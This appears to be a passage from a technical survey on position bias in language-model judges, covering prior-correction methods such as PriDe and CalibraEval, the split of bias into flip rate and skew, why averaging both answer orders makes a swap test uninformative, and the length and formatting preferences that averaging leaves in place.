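|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.167 | 0.750 | 0.61 | stays A |
| 0.55 | 0.917 | 1.125 | 0.45 | changes to B |

With two labels, the correction only changes the threshold. "A" is now chosen only if its probability is above 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the only verdicts that change are those where the probability of "A" is between 0.5 and 0.6.

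With a 5% sample, a pairwise judge needs 1.05 calls per pair on average, compared with 2 for averaging. The saving depends on having probabilities, because a judge that replies with a bare letter has probabilities of 1 and 0, which the correction leaves unchanged. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues got around this for GPT-3.5 Turbo by sampling 100 answers to each prompt, far more than the one extra answer needed to judge a pair in the second order. The correction also barely changes the near-certain probabilities of a judge that writes an explanation first (with the prior above, 0.99 becomes 0.985). PriDe is best suited to typed decision models and to open models whose label probabilities the developer can read directly.

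PriDe doesn't have to distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, because each letter always appears in the same position in an ordinary prompt. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues thought that letters mattered more. When they removed the letters and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to reply with the whole option, the spread of its accuracy across the four positions fell from 5.5 to 1.0 points, while shuffling the letters among the positions left it at 5.1. For judges, position may matter more. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues used JudgeBench to test the Llama-3.1-8B they had trained with the method described in the previous section. It kept 79.0% of its verdicts when only the labels changed and 45.5% when only the order changed.

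### Learning a curve

A single prior shifts every verdict by the same amount on the log-odds scale. *CalibraEval* (2024), a method designed for judges, replaces this fixed shift with a learned mapping. According to Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, the method learns this mapping without correct answers, adjusting the judge's probabilities so that its verdicts stay the same after a swap.

Write $p$ for the probability of "A" in one order, $p'$ for the probability of "A" after the swap, and $h$ for the mapping. After the swap, answer 1 stands behind "B", so it has the same corrected probability in both orders if

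$$h(p) = 1 - h(p').$$

Dividing by a prior is one such mapping. In the example above, it turns 0.80 into 0.727 and 0.36 into 0.273, which add up to 1. A learned curve can take other shapes, for instance to correct a judge that leans towards "A" only when it is unsure. The mapping also has to keep the probabilities in the same order, since mapping everything to one half would satisfy the equation but turn every verdict into a tie.

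These two conditions imply that a single curve can remove every flip only if the judge's probability in one order determines its probability in the other. Suppose the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.80 on two different pairs, but after the swap gives "A" 0.36 on one pair and 0.10 on the other. The equation then requires $h(0.36) = h(0.10)$, which is impossible because $h$ is strictly increasing. This assumption about the judge is weaker than PriDe's because the lean may depend on how confident the judge is, but the lean still may not depend on anything else about the answers.

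*CalibraEval* reports larger average gains in accuracy and in the balance between labels than rival methods achieved. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, who tested both methods as baselines, found the opposite ranking on most of their judge benchmarks. Their consistency figures for Llama-3.1-8B correspond to these flip rates:

| Benchmark | Uncorrected | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 74.8% | 53.8% | 57.9% |
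| PreferenceBench | 77.4% | 30.9% | 55.6% |
| RewardBench | 68.5% | 47.2% | 65.6% |
| JudgeBench | 65.2% | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Both corrections reduced flips on three benchmarks, but many flips remained. On JudgeBench, both raised the flip rate to about 84%. The uncorrected judge was right only 35.0% of the time on that benchmark, well below chance, so some of its replies may have contained no usable verdict. The increase in flips may therefore look larger than it was.

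The same study includes two Qwen models, but some of their figures contradict each other. When a judge has to choose between two answers, its accuracy over both orders cannot exceed the share of pairs it gets right in both orders plus half its flip rate. For PriDe with Qwen3-8B on MT-Bench, that limit is 52.1% plus 16.7%, or 68.8%, but the reported accuracy is 72.6%. The corrected Llama figures pass this check to within 0.2 points.

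### When the assumptions fail

PriDe applies one prior to every item, so it assumes that the lean does not depend on the content. Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024), in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, tested this with a similar correction that scales the label probabilities until they are even on average. They measured how far a model's probabilities for the answers move between two orders, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on reading-comprehension questions with four options, the results were:

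| Correction | Movement between orders | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 61.2% |
| One prior for the whole dataset | 0.58 | 61.9% |
| A separate prior for each question | 0.35 | 66.7% |
| Average over all 24 orders | 0 | 68.3% |

Estimating a separate prior for each question requires all the orders of that question, so it saves no computation and is useful only for diagnosis. It removed nearly half of the movement, while the single prior removed about an eighth, so most of this model's preference for certain labels varied from question to question.

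In the same study, a single prior worked much better for an older judge, FlanT5-11B, which compared the coherence of two summaries. The movement between orders fell from 0.42 to 0.16, and accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.2%. Averaging both orders gave 68.9%. Before the correction, the judge's average lean towards one label was 0.42, the same as the movement between orders, so it must have leaned the same way on nearly every pair.

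The sample must also resemble the later data. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues estimated priors on one group of school subjects and applied them to others. This mostly worked, but accuracy fell slightly when the sets were very different, such as when a prior from humanities questions was applied to another benchmark's science questions. They recommend estimating the prior again when the material changes. Changing the prompt can matter as much. Without examples in the prompt, llama-30B avoided "C", and with five examples it preferred "C". Compressing the model has a similar effect. When Khan and colleagues rounded the weights of their smaller model to 4 bits, the distance between its label choices and an even spread grew from 0.15 to 0.53, where the maximum for four labels is 0.75. A prior measured before compression would have greatly understated the model's preference afterwards.

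Even a representative sample gives only an estimate of the average lean. If the lean varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, fifty pairs give an average with a standard error of about 0.14, and a threshold that ought to be 0.60 typically lands between 0.57 and 0.63. That is accurate enough for most purposes. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found that their priors hardly changed when the sample grew from 2% to 20% of the items. However, even a stable average may be the wrong correction for individual items.

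Some methods that need less computation also assume that the better answers are spread evenly over the labels. They estimate the prior from the answers in their existing order, for example from the average probability of "A" over a log of past verdicts. Suppose a developer always puts a new chatbot's answer under "A", and the new chatbot is better on 70 of 100 pairs. The judge has no bias and always prefers the better answer, with a probability of 0.80 on the 60 clear pairs and 0.55 on the 40 close ones. If the close pairs have the same 70:30 split, the average probability of "A" is 0.58. A method that uses this average as the prior raises the threshold for choosing "A" from 0.50 to 0.58. The verdicts on the 28 close pairs where "A" is better then change to "B", because their probability is only 0.55, and the judge's accuracy falls from 100% to 72%. A method that forces the verdicts to split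 50:50 would have to make at least 20 correct verdicts wrong.

PriDe avoids this harm because it shows every sampled pair in both orders. In this example, the log-odds for "A" are equal and opposite in the two orders, so the estimated prior is 0.5 for each label and no verdict changes. For methods that read a log, shuffling the answers before judging puts the better answer under "A" about half the time, however good each chatbot is. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues rejected raw counts of chosen labels as a measure of bias for the same reason, since the counts also depend on where the correct answers appear in the test.

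### Balance on average and flips on single pairs

Prior correction aims to make the judge choose each label equally often over many pairs, while averaging over both orders makes each verdict independent of order. Liusie and colleagues point out that a judge that never reacts to order cannot favor a label, but a judge that favors no label on average can still react to order on every pair.

The log-odds model makes the difference precise. Let pair $i$ have a preference $q_i$ for answer 1 and its own lean $b_i$ towards "A", and let the correction subtract the average lean $\bar b$. The corrected log-odds of "A" are

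$$q_i + b_i - \bar b \quad \text{in one order}, \qquad -q_i + b_i - \bar b \quad \text{in the other}.$$

The judge therefore picks the same answer in both orders only if

$$|q_i| > |b_i - \bar b|.$$

If every pair has the same lean, the right side is zero and the flips disappear after one call per pair. If half the pairs have a lean of +1 and the other half have a lean of −1, the average lean is zero, so the correction does nothing and every pair with a preference smaller than 1 flips, even though the labels are balanced.

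The correction can also create flips. With a prior of 0.6, $\bar b$ is 0.405. Before the correction, a pair with no lean of its own and a preference of 0.2 has log-odds for "A" of 0.2 and −0.2 in the two orders, so it does not flip. The correction lowers these to −0.205 and −0.605, so the judge picks "B" in both orders and the pair flips.

A swap test can still find these flips in the corrected judge, but not in an averaged one. For FlanT5-3B, a smaller judge in Liusie and colleagues' summary comparisons, the correction reduced the average lean towards one label from 0.16 to 0.03, but the movement between orders fell only from 0.20 to 0.15. Checking only the balance of labels would have made the problem look almost solved.

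### Splitting the bias into flip rate and skew

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, October 2026) shows exactly how balance and flips are related. Suppose a model sees each question in a set of orders that puts every option under every label equally often. Let $f$ be the distribution of all the model's choices over the $K$ labels. The standard deviation of $f$ across the labels measures how unevenly the model uses them.

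A question on which the model always picks the same option cannot make $f$ uneven, because that option appears under each label equally often. Only flipping questions can. If $F$ is the flip rate (with more than two options, the share of questions on which the chosen option changes at least once) and $g$ is the distribution of labels chosen on those questions, then

$$f = (1 - F)\,\tfrac{1}{K} + F g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f - \tfrac{1}{K} = F\left(g - \tfrac{1}{K}\right),$$

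and therefore

$$\operatorname{std}(f) = F \cdot \operatorname{std}(g).$$

Ok and colleagues call $\operatorname{std}(g)$ the positional skew. It is large when the flipping answers concentrate on a few labels and zero when they spread evenly. The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for every model, but only when the orders are balanced. With random sets of four orders, its two sides typically differed by about a sixth.

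For a pairwise judge that sees both orders, $\operatorname{std}(f)$ is the position bias of the first section, $|a - b|/2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the shares of pairs on which the judge picks "A" or "B" in both orders. The flip rate is $a + b$, so the skew is $|a - b|/(2(a+b))$. Two judges can have the same position bias and behave very differently:

| | "A" in both orders | "B" in both orders | Flip rate | Skew | Position bias |
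|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 25% | 15% | 40% | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Judge 2 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Dividing by a prior can help Judge 2 a lot, because all its flips go the same way. For Judge 1, it might even out the two shares at 20% each but still leave 40% of the verdicts dependent on order. Jev's flips in one study had almost no common direction, so a prior correction would have almost nothing to remove. PriDe's estimation sample already includes each pair in both orders, so a developer can calculate both factors from it before deciding whether the correction is worthwhile.

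Ok and colleagues measured the flip rate and the skew for 41 open-weight models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. The flip rate fell as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95), and flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. The skew was only weakly related to accuracy (−0.33) and instead followed the label prior. Dividing by the estimated prior reduced the skew by about 36% and the flip rate by 2%. As a control, they assigned the same prior values to the wrong letters, which raised the skew by about 34%.

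They then compared several mitigations on the benchmarks with at least three options. "Batch calibration" divides each label's probability by that label's plain average. The "reversal product" runs each question with its options in a given order and in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and picks the option with the largest product. The changes in flip rate and skew below are averaged on a log scale and converted to percentages.

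| Method | Flip rate | Skew | Accuracy gap between labels | Rankings that reverse | Accuracy | Same wrong answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Batch calibration | −3% | −39% | 8.2 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.5 points |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
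| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

The accuracy gap is the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy when the correct answer is always placed under one label and that label is varied. "Rankings that reverse" counts pairs of models whose order of accuracy depends on how the options are arranged. PriDe and the reversal product narrow the gap by similar amounts, so the gap alone doesn't distinguish them. But as many rankings reverse with PriDe as with no correction, because PriDe hardly changes how many answers depend on order.

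PriDe's flip rate of "0%" hides changes in both directions. On average, 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started, as the log-odds model would predict when label preferences differ between questions. With the reversal product, 15.9% stopped and 0.9% started. About two in five of the questions that stopped flipping settled on a wrong answer, usually the one the model had already chosen most often. This explains why the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose more than accuracy did.

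The reversal product removes only part of the skew, because reversing four options pairs "A" with "D" and "B" with "C". This cancels a preference that rises or falls steadily from "A" to "D", but not a preference for the outer labels over the inner ones. With two options, a reversal is a swap, so the product removes every flip and amounts to averaging the log-odds. Ok and colleagues therefore left two-option benchmarks out of this comparison, and the product's figures do not apply to pairwise judges. The finding about prior corrections applies better to pairwise judges, since PriDe and batch calibration also lowered the skew much more than the flip rate when Ok and colleagues included the two-option benchmarks.

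The open models in this study date mostly from 2024 and 2025 and chose a letter without reasoning first. Ok and colleagues also tested three newer commercial models on 535 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and asked for a one-letter reply. They compared how often an answer changed when the same prompt was repeated and when the options were rotated:

| Model | Changes on repetition | Changes on rotation | Spread over the labels, std(f) |
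|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 0.0007 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 0.0030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 0.0038 |

GPT-6 Luna was the only model for which rotation caused clearly more changes than repetition, and a conservative statistical test detected no uneven label use in any of the three. On questions like these, a prior correction would have almost no label preference to divide out. The remaining changes are mostly random variation, which a fixed prior cannot reduce.

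## Why a judge built to be invariant cannot fail the test

Some pairs still flip after a prior correction, so a developer can learn something about the corrected judge by swapping the answers. Averaging over both orders makes flips impossible, so the developer knows the result of the swap test before running it and learns nothing about the judge from it.

### The argument step by step

1. A judging procedure passes a swap test on a pair if it reaches the same verdict in both orders. In the definition of Ai and colleagues, a tie passes only if it is still a tie after the swap.
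2. The averaged judge meets this condition on every pair, because swapping the answers only reverses the sign of its margin. The algebra needs no assumption about the raw judge.
3. The averaged judge therefore passes with probability 1 if the raw judge inside it is good, and with probability 1 if the raw judge is bad.
4. A result that is equally probable under two hypotheses gives no reason to prefer either one.
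5. So a pass gives no reason to believe that the raw judge is good.

Bayes' rule puts a number on the fourth step:

$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a developer thinks a raw judge is as likely to be good as bad, and sets a flip-rate limit that 80% of good raw judges and 20% of bad ones meet. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a pass raises the probability that the judge is good from 50% to 80%. For an averaged judge the ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 50%.

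The averaged judge passes the swap test whatever the raw judge is like. A pass is therefore no evidence about any property of the raw judge, including whether it has position bias, which the test was designed to detect.

### Three raw judges

The table compares three judges: one that always picks the first answer, one that always picks the longer answer, and a good one that usually picks the better answer but slightly prefers whichever comes first. It shows each judge alone, after averaging, and when software sorts the two answers by their text and asks the judge only once.

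| Raw judge | Swap test on the raw judge | Averaged over both orders | Sorted, then one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | flips on every pair | tie on every pair | picks the alphabetically first answer |
| Always picks the longer answer | never flips | picks the longer answer | picks the longer answer |
| Good, slight preference for first place | flips on some close pairs | usually picks the better answer | usually picks the better answer, leans to the alphabetically first one on close pairs |

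Every entry in the last two columns passes the swap test. Sorting comes from Zhang and colleagues, who combine it with rotations of the option list. After sorting, the prompt depends only on which options there are, so every original order produces the same probabilities. With sorting alone, the always-first judge remains fully biased. It passes the swap test on every pair and always picks a winner, but its choice depends only on how the answers are spelled.

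The swap test works better on the raw judges, where it separates the always-first judge from the good one. But it can't show that the length judge is worse than the good one. The length judge actually scores better, because it never flips, while the good judge flips on some close pairs.

Real judges come close to the always-first case. One is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, in the data of Liu and colleagues. Another example is an evaluator described by Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*. It is a small network that reads a language model's internal states and predicts which of two replies a person preferred. On 8,552 test pairs it was right 94.9% of the time when the preferred reply came first and 19.2% of the time when that reply came second. On 75.8% of the pairs it picked whichever reply came first. Averaged over both orders, it was right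 on 64.7%. (A judge that always picked the longer reply would have been right on 52.9% of the same pairs.)

An earlier version of the paper reported an accuracy of 95.2% and included a check for order effects. Kirin had swapped the replies on 100 pairs and found that the scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94, which looked like the behavior of a sound evaluator. In the notation used for averaging, the two scores are $q + b$ and $-q + b$, where $b$ is the place preference. If $b$ is the same for every pair, the correlation is exactly −1, however large $b$ is, because adding a constant to the scores doesn't change their correlation. The check therefore could not detect a constant place preference. The flip rate can't detect one after averaging either, because averaging removes $b$ from the scores.

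### Invariance and sensitivity are independent

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (not the group behind *Ideation Arena*) make the general point about evaluators. They sort edits to an item into two classes, depending on whether the edit changes the correct verdict. Rewording a sentence in a different register usually leaves the correct verdict alone. Changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" can reverse it, if the question is whether a claim goes further than its evidence. They then define two rates:

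$$S = P(\text{verdict stays} \mid \text{edit should not matter}), \qquad R = P(\text{verdict changes} \mid \text{edit changes the correct verdict}).$$

$S$ is invariance and $R$ is sensitivity. (This sensitivity is a share of changed verdicts, while the $\gamma$ of Liu and colleagues is a slope in log-odds.) The four extreme combinations are:

| | High sensitivity | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
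| High invariance | valid | insensitive: reliable, but measuring something else |
| Low invariance | unstable: may change its verdict after any edit | invalid |

Chen and colleagues prove that every combination of $S$ and $R$ between 0 and 1 is possible. They construct a judge that keeps its verdict with probability $s$ after an edit that should not matter, and changes it with probability $r$ after an edit that should. Because the two rules apply to different inputs, $s$ and $r$ can be set separately, which gives $S = s$ and $R = r$. A perfectly invariant judge can therefore have any sensitivity from 0 to 1. A judge that gives the same verdict on everything scores $S = 1$ and $R = 0$. The always-first judge is such a judge after averaging, because it then calls every pair a tie.

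Merging the two rates into one score does not help. A judge that never changes its verdict and a judge that changes it after every edit both average one half, so any pass mark will either pass both or fail both. If a developer measures invariance only with swaps, every averaged judge is guaranteed half the available points.

A judge can become less sensitive to real differences in quality without any averaging. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied judges that favor answers decorated with citations and source labels. They tested increasingly strict instructions to ignore this decoration. With the plainest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose a slightly worse answer with citations over a better one without them in 50.5% of cases, and the stricter prompts reduced this to zero. The stricter prompts also succeeded on pairs that differ only in decoration, where a tie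 is correct. But they produced ties on pairs with a real difference in reasoning too, even though both human annotators preferred the same answer on 91 of 100 such pairs. Accuracy on plainly right and wrong answers stayed at 93% or above, so a check with obvious errors would have missed the loss.

The independence proof constructs a judge that has to recognise which class an edit belongs to, and no real judge works that way. The proof rules out a logical connection between invariance and sensitivity, but the two could still go together in practice. Feng and colleagues and Ok and colleagues both found that consistency correlates with accuracy among raw judges, so a low flip rate in a raw judge is some evidence of competence. Averaging removes this evidence because it gives every judge a flip rate of zero, which can no longer correlate with accuracy.

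### Flips that can still occur

The second step of the argument assumes that the software computes the average correctly, that the tester changes only the order of the answers, and that the raw judge gives the same output whenever it sees the same input. Any of these assumptions can fail, and the averaged judge can then change its verdict when the answers are swapped.

Suppose a programmer forgets to convert the reversed-order verdict back to the original order, so the software computes $(V(x,y) + V(y,x))/2$ when it should subtract. This number is the same for both orders, so when it is positive, the judge picks whichever answer the tester lists first. Swapping the order therefore flips the verdict on every pair unless the number is exactly zero, and a test on a few dozen pairs exposes the error.

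The swap test misses other errors. If the software stores replies by pair without recording the order, the second call returns the first call's reply. The two margins are then equal, so their difference is zero and every pair ends in a tie. The judge passes the swap test, and only a check of decisiveness reveals the fault. A swap test is still worth running on an averaged judge to check the code, and it needs no more pairs than other code checks do.

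The test can also still detect sensitivity to changes outside the averaged set. Reversing the list still changed some answers after Zhang and colleagues had averaged over rotations. The tester needs enough orderings that the average does not include. Ok and colleagues ran six models on all 24 orderings of four options, and the four cyclic shifts revealed only 76.9% of the questions on which a model's correctness depended on the order. If the options were sorted first, even the reversal test would pass every time, but the model would still react to neighboring options as it did before. With two answers, averaging over both orders covers every possible ordering, so the tester has to change something else, such as the labels or the wording of the instructions.

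*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini changed an average of 13.3% and 13.9% of their verdicts on identical prompts at a temperature of 1, and the rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions for each judge. An averaged judge built on such a model will sometimes give contradictory verdicts in a swap test. But the raw judge receives the same two prompts whichever answer the tester lists first, so a swap changes the averaged verdict exactly as often, in expectation, as a repetition does. The excess measure of Lukassen and colleagues subtracts the changes on repetition, so its expected value is zero for every averaged judge.

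A judge with more position bias can even have fewer remaining flips. The judge in the earlier examples has a preference of 1 for answer 1 and of 2 for first place. When the tie rule combines its two sampled letters, the judge picks answer 1 in 25.6% of runs and answer 2 in 3.5%, so two runs pick opposite winners in $2 \times 0.256 \times 0.035$, or 1.8%, of cases. A judge with the same preference for answer 1 and no position bias picks answer 1 in 53.4% of runs and answer 2 in 7.2%, so two runs pick opposite winners in 7.7% of cases. The always-first judge never picks opposite winners. Ranking the three judges by fewest remaining flips would put the always-first judge at the top and the unbiased one at the bottom.

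Drawing the orders at random preserves more of the evidence of position effects. If the software tosses a coin for the order and asks once, the always-first judge contradicts itself half the time when the run is repeated. With several random orderings of a longer list, judges with strong position effects also tend to vary more from run to run. Here too, the tester can repeat the run, and swapping the order adds nothing.

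### Keeping both verdicts

A developer can always test the raw judge, and averaging already requires querying it in both orders. Feng and colleagues query each pair in both orders to keep position bias out of their benchmark. On 1,120 pairs, they also counted how often the two verdicts contradicted each other. This happened on 76.2% of pairs for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. All three rates would be zero if measured after averaging.

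Measuring a judge's preference for a place requires software that saves both verdicts and the order that produced each, because the preference can't be worked out from the average. An average lead of 1 for answer A over answer B can come from A leading by 1 in both orders, which shows no preference for a place. It can also come from A leading by 3 when shown first and trailing by 1 when shown second, which shows a first-place preference of 2.

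Recording only the averaged probability hides which judges a developer could repair. Compare a judge with a sensitivity of 1 and a first-place preference of 2 with a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.42 and no position bias. When answer 1 is better by one unit, averaging over both orders gives it win probabilities of 0.611 and 0.603, so on close pairs the two judges look almost equally weak. With the separate verdicts, a model with a position term can recover the first judge's full sensitivity, while the second judge has no hidden sensitivity to recover.

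A developer can check before running a test whether it could separate the judges that matter. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this for tests of reasoning in *Beyond Local Accuracy*. They list possible behaviors, work out what each would produce under the planned observations, and check whether any two that differ in the property of interest produce the same record. The check needs no calls to a model. Seven different behaviors looked identical on the unmodified problems alone, but the full set of 36 observations separated all seven. Two well-chosen observations were enough to identify the property of interest.

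The same check works on the three raw judges above. After averaging, all three pass a swap test, however many pairs the tester uses, so the test can't tell them apart. A swap test on the raw judges separates the always-first judge from the other two. Judging one pair in both orders separates all three if the better answer is the shorter one and the gap in quality is wide enough for the good judge to pick it both times. The length judge picks the longer answer both times, and the always-first judge picks a different answer in each order. Only this last test requires the tester to know which answer is better.

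### Passes that come from easy items

A raw judge can also pass a swap test because the pairs are too easy. Suppose a judge favors the first answer by 1 in log-odds and every pair has a quality gap of 4. Its log-odds for the better answer are 5 when that answer comes first and 3 when it comes second, so if it always reports its more likely verdict, it never flips. An unbiased judge wouldn't flip on these pairs either, so passing doesn't show that a judge is unbiased. On pairs with a gap of 0.5, the biased judge's log-odds are 1.5 and −0.5, and it flips every time. Harder pairs therefore reveal this judge's bias, but an averaged judge would pass on any pairs.

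Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, found this problem in multiple-choice tests. Tamba ran every ordering of the options for questions from five subjects of MMLU, a general knowledge test, on four commercial models. Over 24,000 calls, position bias was statistically detectable only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, models made too few errors to reveal a preferred position. Tamba concludes that a missing signal there means the bias can't be measured, not that it is absent. Every leading model scores above that range on standard MMLU. Ok and colleagues detected no uneven label use in three newer commercial models on MMLU questions, and the same caution applies to that result.

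A ceiling of this kind is unlikely to explain the small excesses of Lukassen and colleagues' 2026 language model judges, because the judges' accuracy on the position test was well below 95%. However, Tamba's limits come from questions with four options and a known answer, and may be different for judges that compare two answers.

The school texts of Brocai and Becker show the effect in judges. On the quarter of pairs with the widest quality gap, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-14B kept 96% and 97% of their verdicts when the two texts were swapped. On the quarter with the narrowest gap, they kept 57% and 73%. The two judges would have seemed equally stable if tested only on the easy pairs. Close pairs are therefore better for detecting position bias, even though distant pairs are better for choosing a judge to rank texts.

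### A sufficient fix or a compromise

Many developers average the two orders for fairness and aren't looking for evidence about the judge. *CodeHOI* (2026), which evaluates AI agents that write code to animate hands handling objects, had four current models judge the same 120 pairs of results in both orders. Reversing the order changed 11.7% to 20.0% of each model's preferences, with Claude Opus 5.5 at the top of that range. The paper argues for judging both orders because this keeps the bias from favoring either result. Invariance by construction is useful for that purpose because it holds for every pair, whereas a swap test covers only the pairs that someone tried.

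*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, using four judges and both orders. The advantage of being shown first averaged 8.6 points and reached 25 points for one system. Showing the systems in a fixed order would introduce a bias 1.23 times as large as the median difference the evaluation was trying to detect. The study averages the two orders for its main result but keeps order as a separate factor in the analysis, so readers get both a fair comparison and the size of the position effect.

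On this view, averaging is a sufficient fix because it removes order dependence by construction. *Hearing the Order* (2025), a study of position bias in models that process audio, describes averaging over permutations as a method that consistently reduces position bias and makes evaluation more reliable.

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained open models of 7 to 33 billion parameters to judge as GPT-4 does, and found that these judges preferred the first answer. They call judging twice and declaring a tie when the verdicts disagree "a compromise" that takes twice the time, ignores the underlying bias and does not make the judge more reliable. They instead train the judge on every example in both orders.

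The two sides mean different things by "reliable". Zhu and colleagues measure the reliability of the raw judge by comparing its verdicts before and after a swap. Averaging happens outside the raw judge, so it cannot change reliability by their measure. *Hearing the Order* is about the reliability of the whole evaluation, which averaging does change. Both claims can be right, because one concerns the competence of the judge and the other the order-fairness of the final procedure.

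Li and Ding distinguish validity (whether the judge's criterion matches the quality people care about) from measurement (whether the procedure returns what the judge concluded). Averaging over orders improves measurement by recovering the judge's own preference to the extent that position effects are additive, but it does not change the criterion.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the final verdict agrees better with people, which is an empirical question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* concludes that removing the bias is mechanical, but that agreement with human ratings improves mainly for judges with a strong position bias. The same pattern appeared within one model, Kirin's evaluator, whose preference for the first position grew and then vanished during training. After the second of five passes through the training data, when the preference was largest, showing each pair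 once in a random order would have given an accuracy of 57.1%, against 64.7% for averaging. After the fourth and fifth passes, when the preference had gone, a random order gave 65.1% and averaging about the same. Averaged accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 65.3% over the course of training, so someone who saw only that figure would not have known that the evaluator had at one stage mostly followed position.

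Brocai and Becker have the strongest evidence that averaging can make a badly biased judge useful. When the order of the school texts was swapped, Gemma-3-4B kept only 22% of its verdicts, and every flip favored the first text. GPT-5.4-nano kept 78%. Yet the rankings built from their verdicts in both orders correlated almost equally well with the human ranking, at 0.68 for Gemma and 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano. The few pairs on which Gemma kept its verdict were mostly far apart in quality, and they were enough to rank the texts. Someone who wants only the ranking therefore loses little by using Gemma. It would be a poor choice for picking the better of two similar drafts, because its verdict on most close pairs changes with their order.

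Zhu and colleagues' criticism is also stronger against the tie rule, which is the method they describe, than against averaging margins. Suppose an edit makes answer 1 worse, so that the judge's preference for it falls from 1 to −1, while its preference for whichever answer comes first stays at 2. With answer 1 first, the raw judge's log-odds for it fall from 3 to 1, and it still picks answer 1. With answer 1 second, they fall from −1 to −3, and it still picks answer 2. The tie rule gives a tie before and after the edit, so like the raw judge it misses the change. The averaged margin moves from 1 to −1, and the winner changes. Chen and colleagues expect remedies that raise agreement, such as combining several verdicts, to have no predictable effect on sensitivity. That holds for the tie rule in this example, but averaging margins raises sensitivity wherever position was hiding a preference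 the judge already had. Kirin's evaluator shows this on a large scale. On the three quarters of pairs where it followed position, the tie rule names no winner, while the averaged scores picked the preferred reply about 60% of the time.

Training on both orders, as Zhu and colleagues propose, changes the raw judge. The trained judge can still fail a swap test, so a pass on new pairs is evidence that it has learned to ignore order. That pass is weaker evidence of competence than a pass by a judge that was not trained to be consistent.

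## Errors that remain and the measurements that can still find them

A judge that ignores the order of two answers can still prefer one for its length, formatting or tone. Averaging over both orders cancels only the preference for a position, because these features stay with the answer when it changes position, just as its quality does.

### What moves with the answer

Suppose the judge's preference for answer 1, the $q$ of the averaging formulas, is a sum:

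$$q = q_{\text{quality}} + q_{\text{length}} + q_{\text{format}} + q_{\text{tone}}.$$

Each term is the part of the preference that comes from one kind of difference between the answers. Swapping the answers moves all these differences together, so averaging over both orders leaves the whole sum.

Position bias can hide a judge's other biases, such as a preference for formatting, and averaging over both orders then exposes them. Suppose chatbot 1 writes slightly better answers in plain prose, while chatbot 2 uses headings and bullet points. On every pair, the judge's log-odds shift by 0.5 toward chatbot 1 for quality, by 1 toward chatbot 2 for formatting, and by 2 toward whichever answer comes first. The log-odds for chatbot 1's answer are therefore $0.5 - 1 + 2 = 1.5$ in first place and $0.5 - 1 - 2 = -2.5$ in second place. If the raw judge reports its more likely verdict, it always picks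 the first answer, so with random orders each chatbot wins about half the pairs. Averaging the two log-odds gives −0.5, so the averaged judge picks chatbot 2 on every pair, regardless of order, even though its answers are slightly worse.

Soumik measured judges' preferences for markdown and for longer answers, using pairs that an unbiased judge should call a tie. One set has the same content in markdown (the notation for headings, bullet points and bold type) and in plain prose. Each version appears in both positions, so the scores are already averaged over order. In another set of 50 pairs, one answer is a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the markdown (or longer) answer minus the share on which it prefers the other.

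| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

None of these judges had a position score above 0.04 on identical answers. If a tie counts as half a win, a score of 0.04 means the favored answer wins 52% of the time, and a score of 0.76 means it wins 88% of the time. The tie rule moved the markdown scores by at most 0.06, because a judge that prefers markdown in both positions gives the same verdict in both orders. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped more, lowering the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.76 to 0.60 and that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.68 to 0.49, but both judges still had a strong preference for markdown.

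The judges' length preferences differ in sign, so no single correction fits them all. With 50 pairs, the standard error of a score can be as large as 0.14, so Claude's −0.12 may be due to chance. Llama's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences for longer answers are too large to be due to chance.

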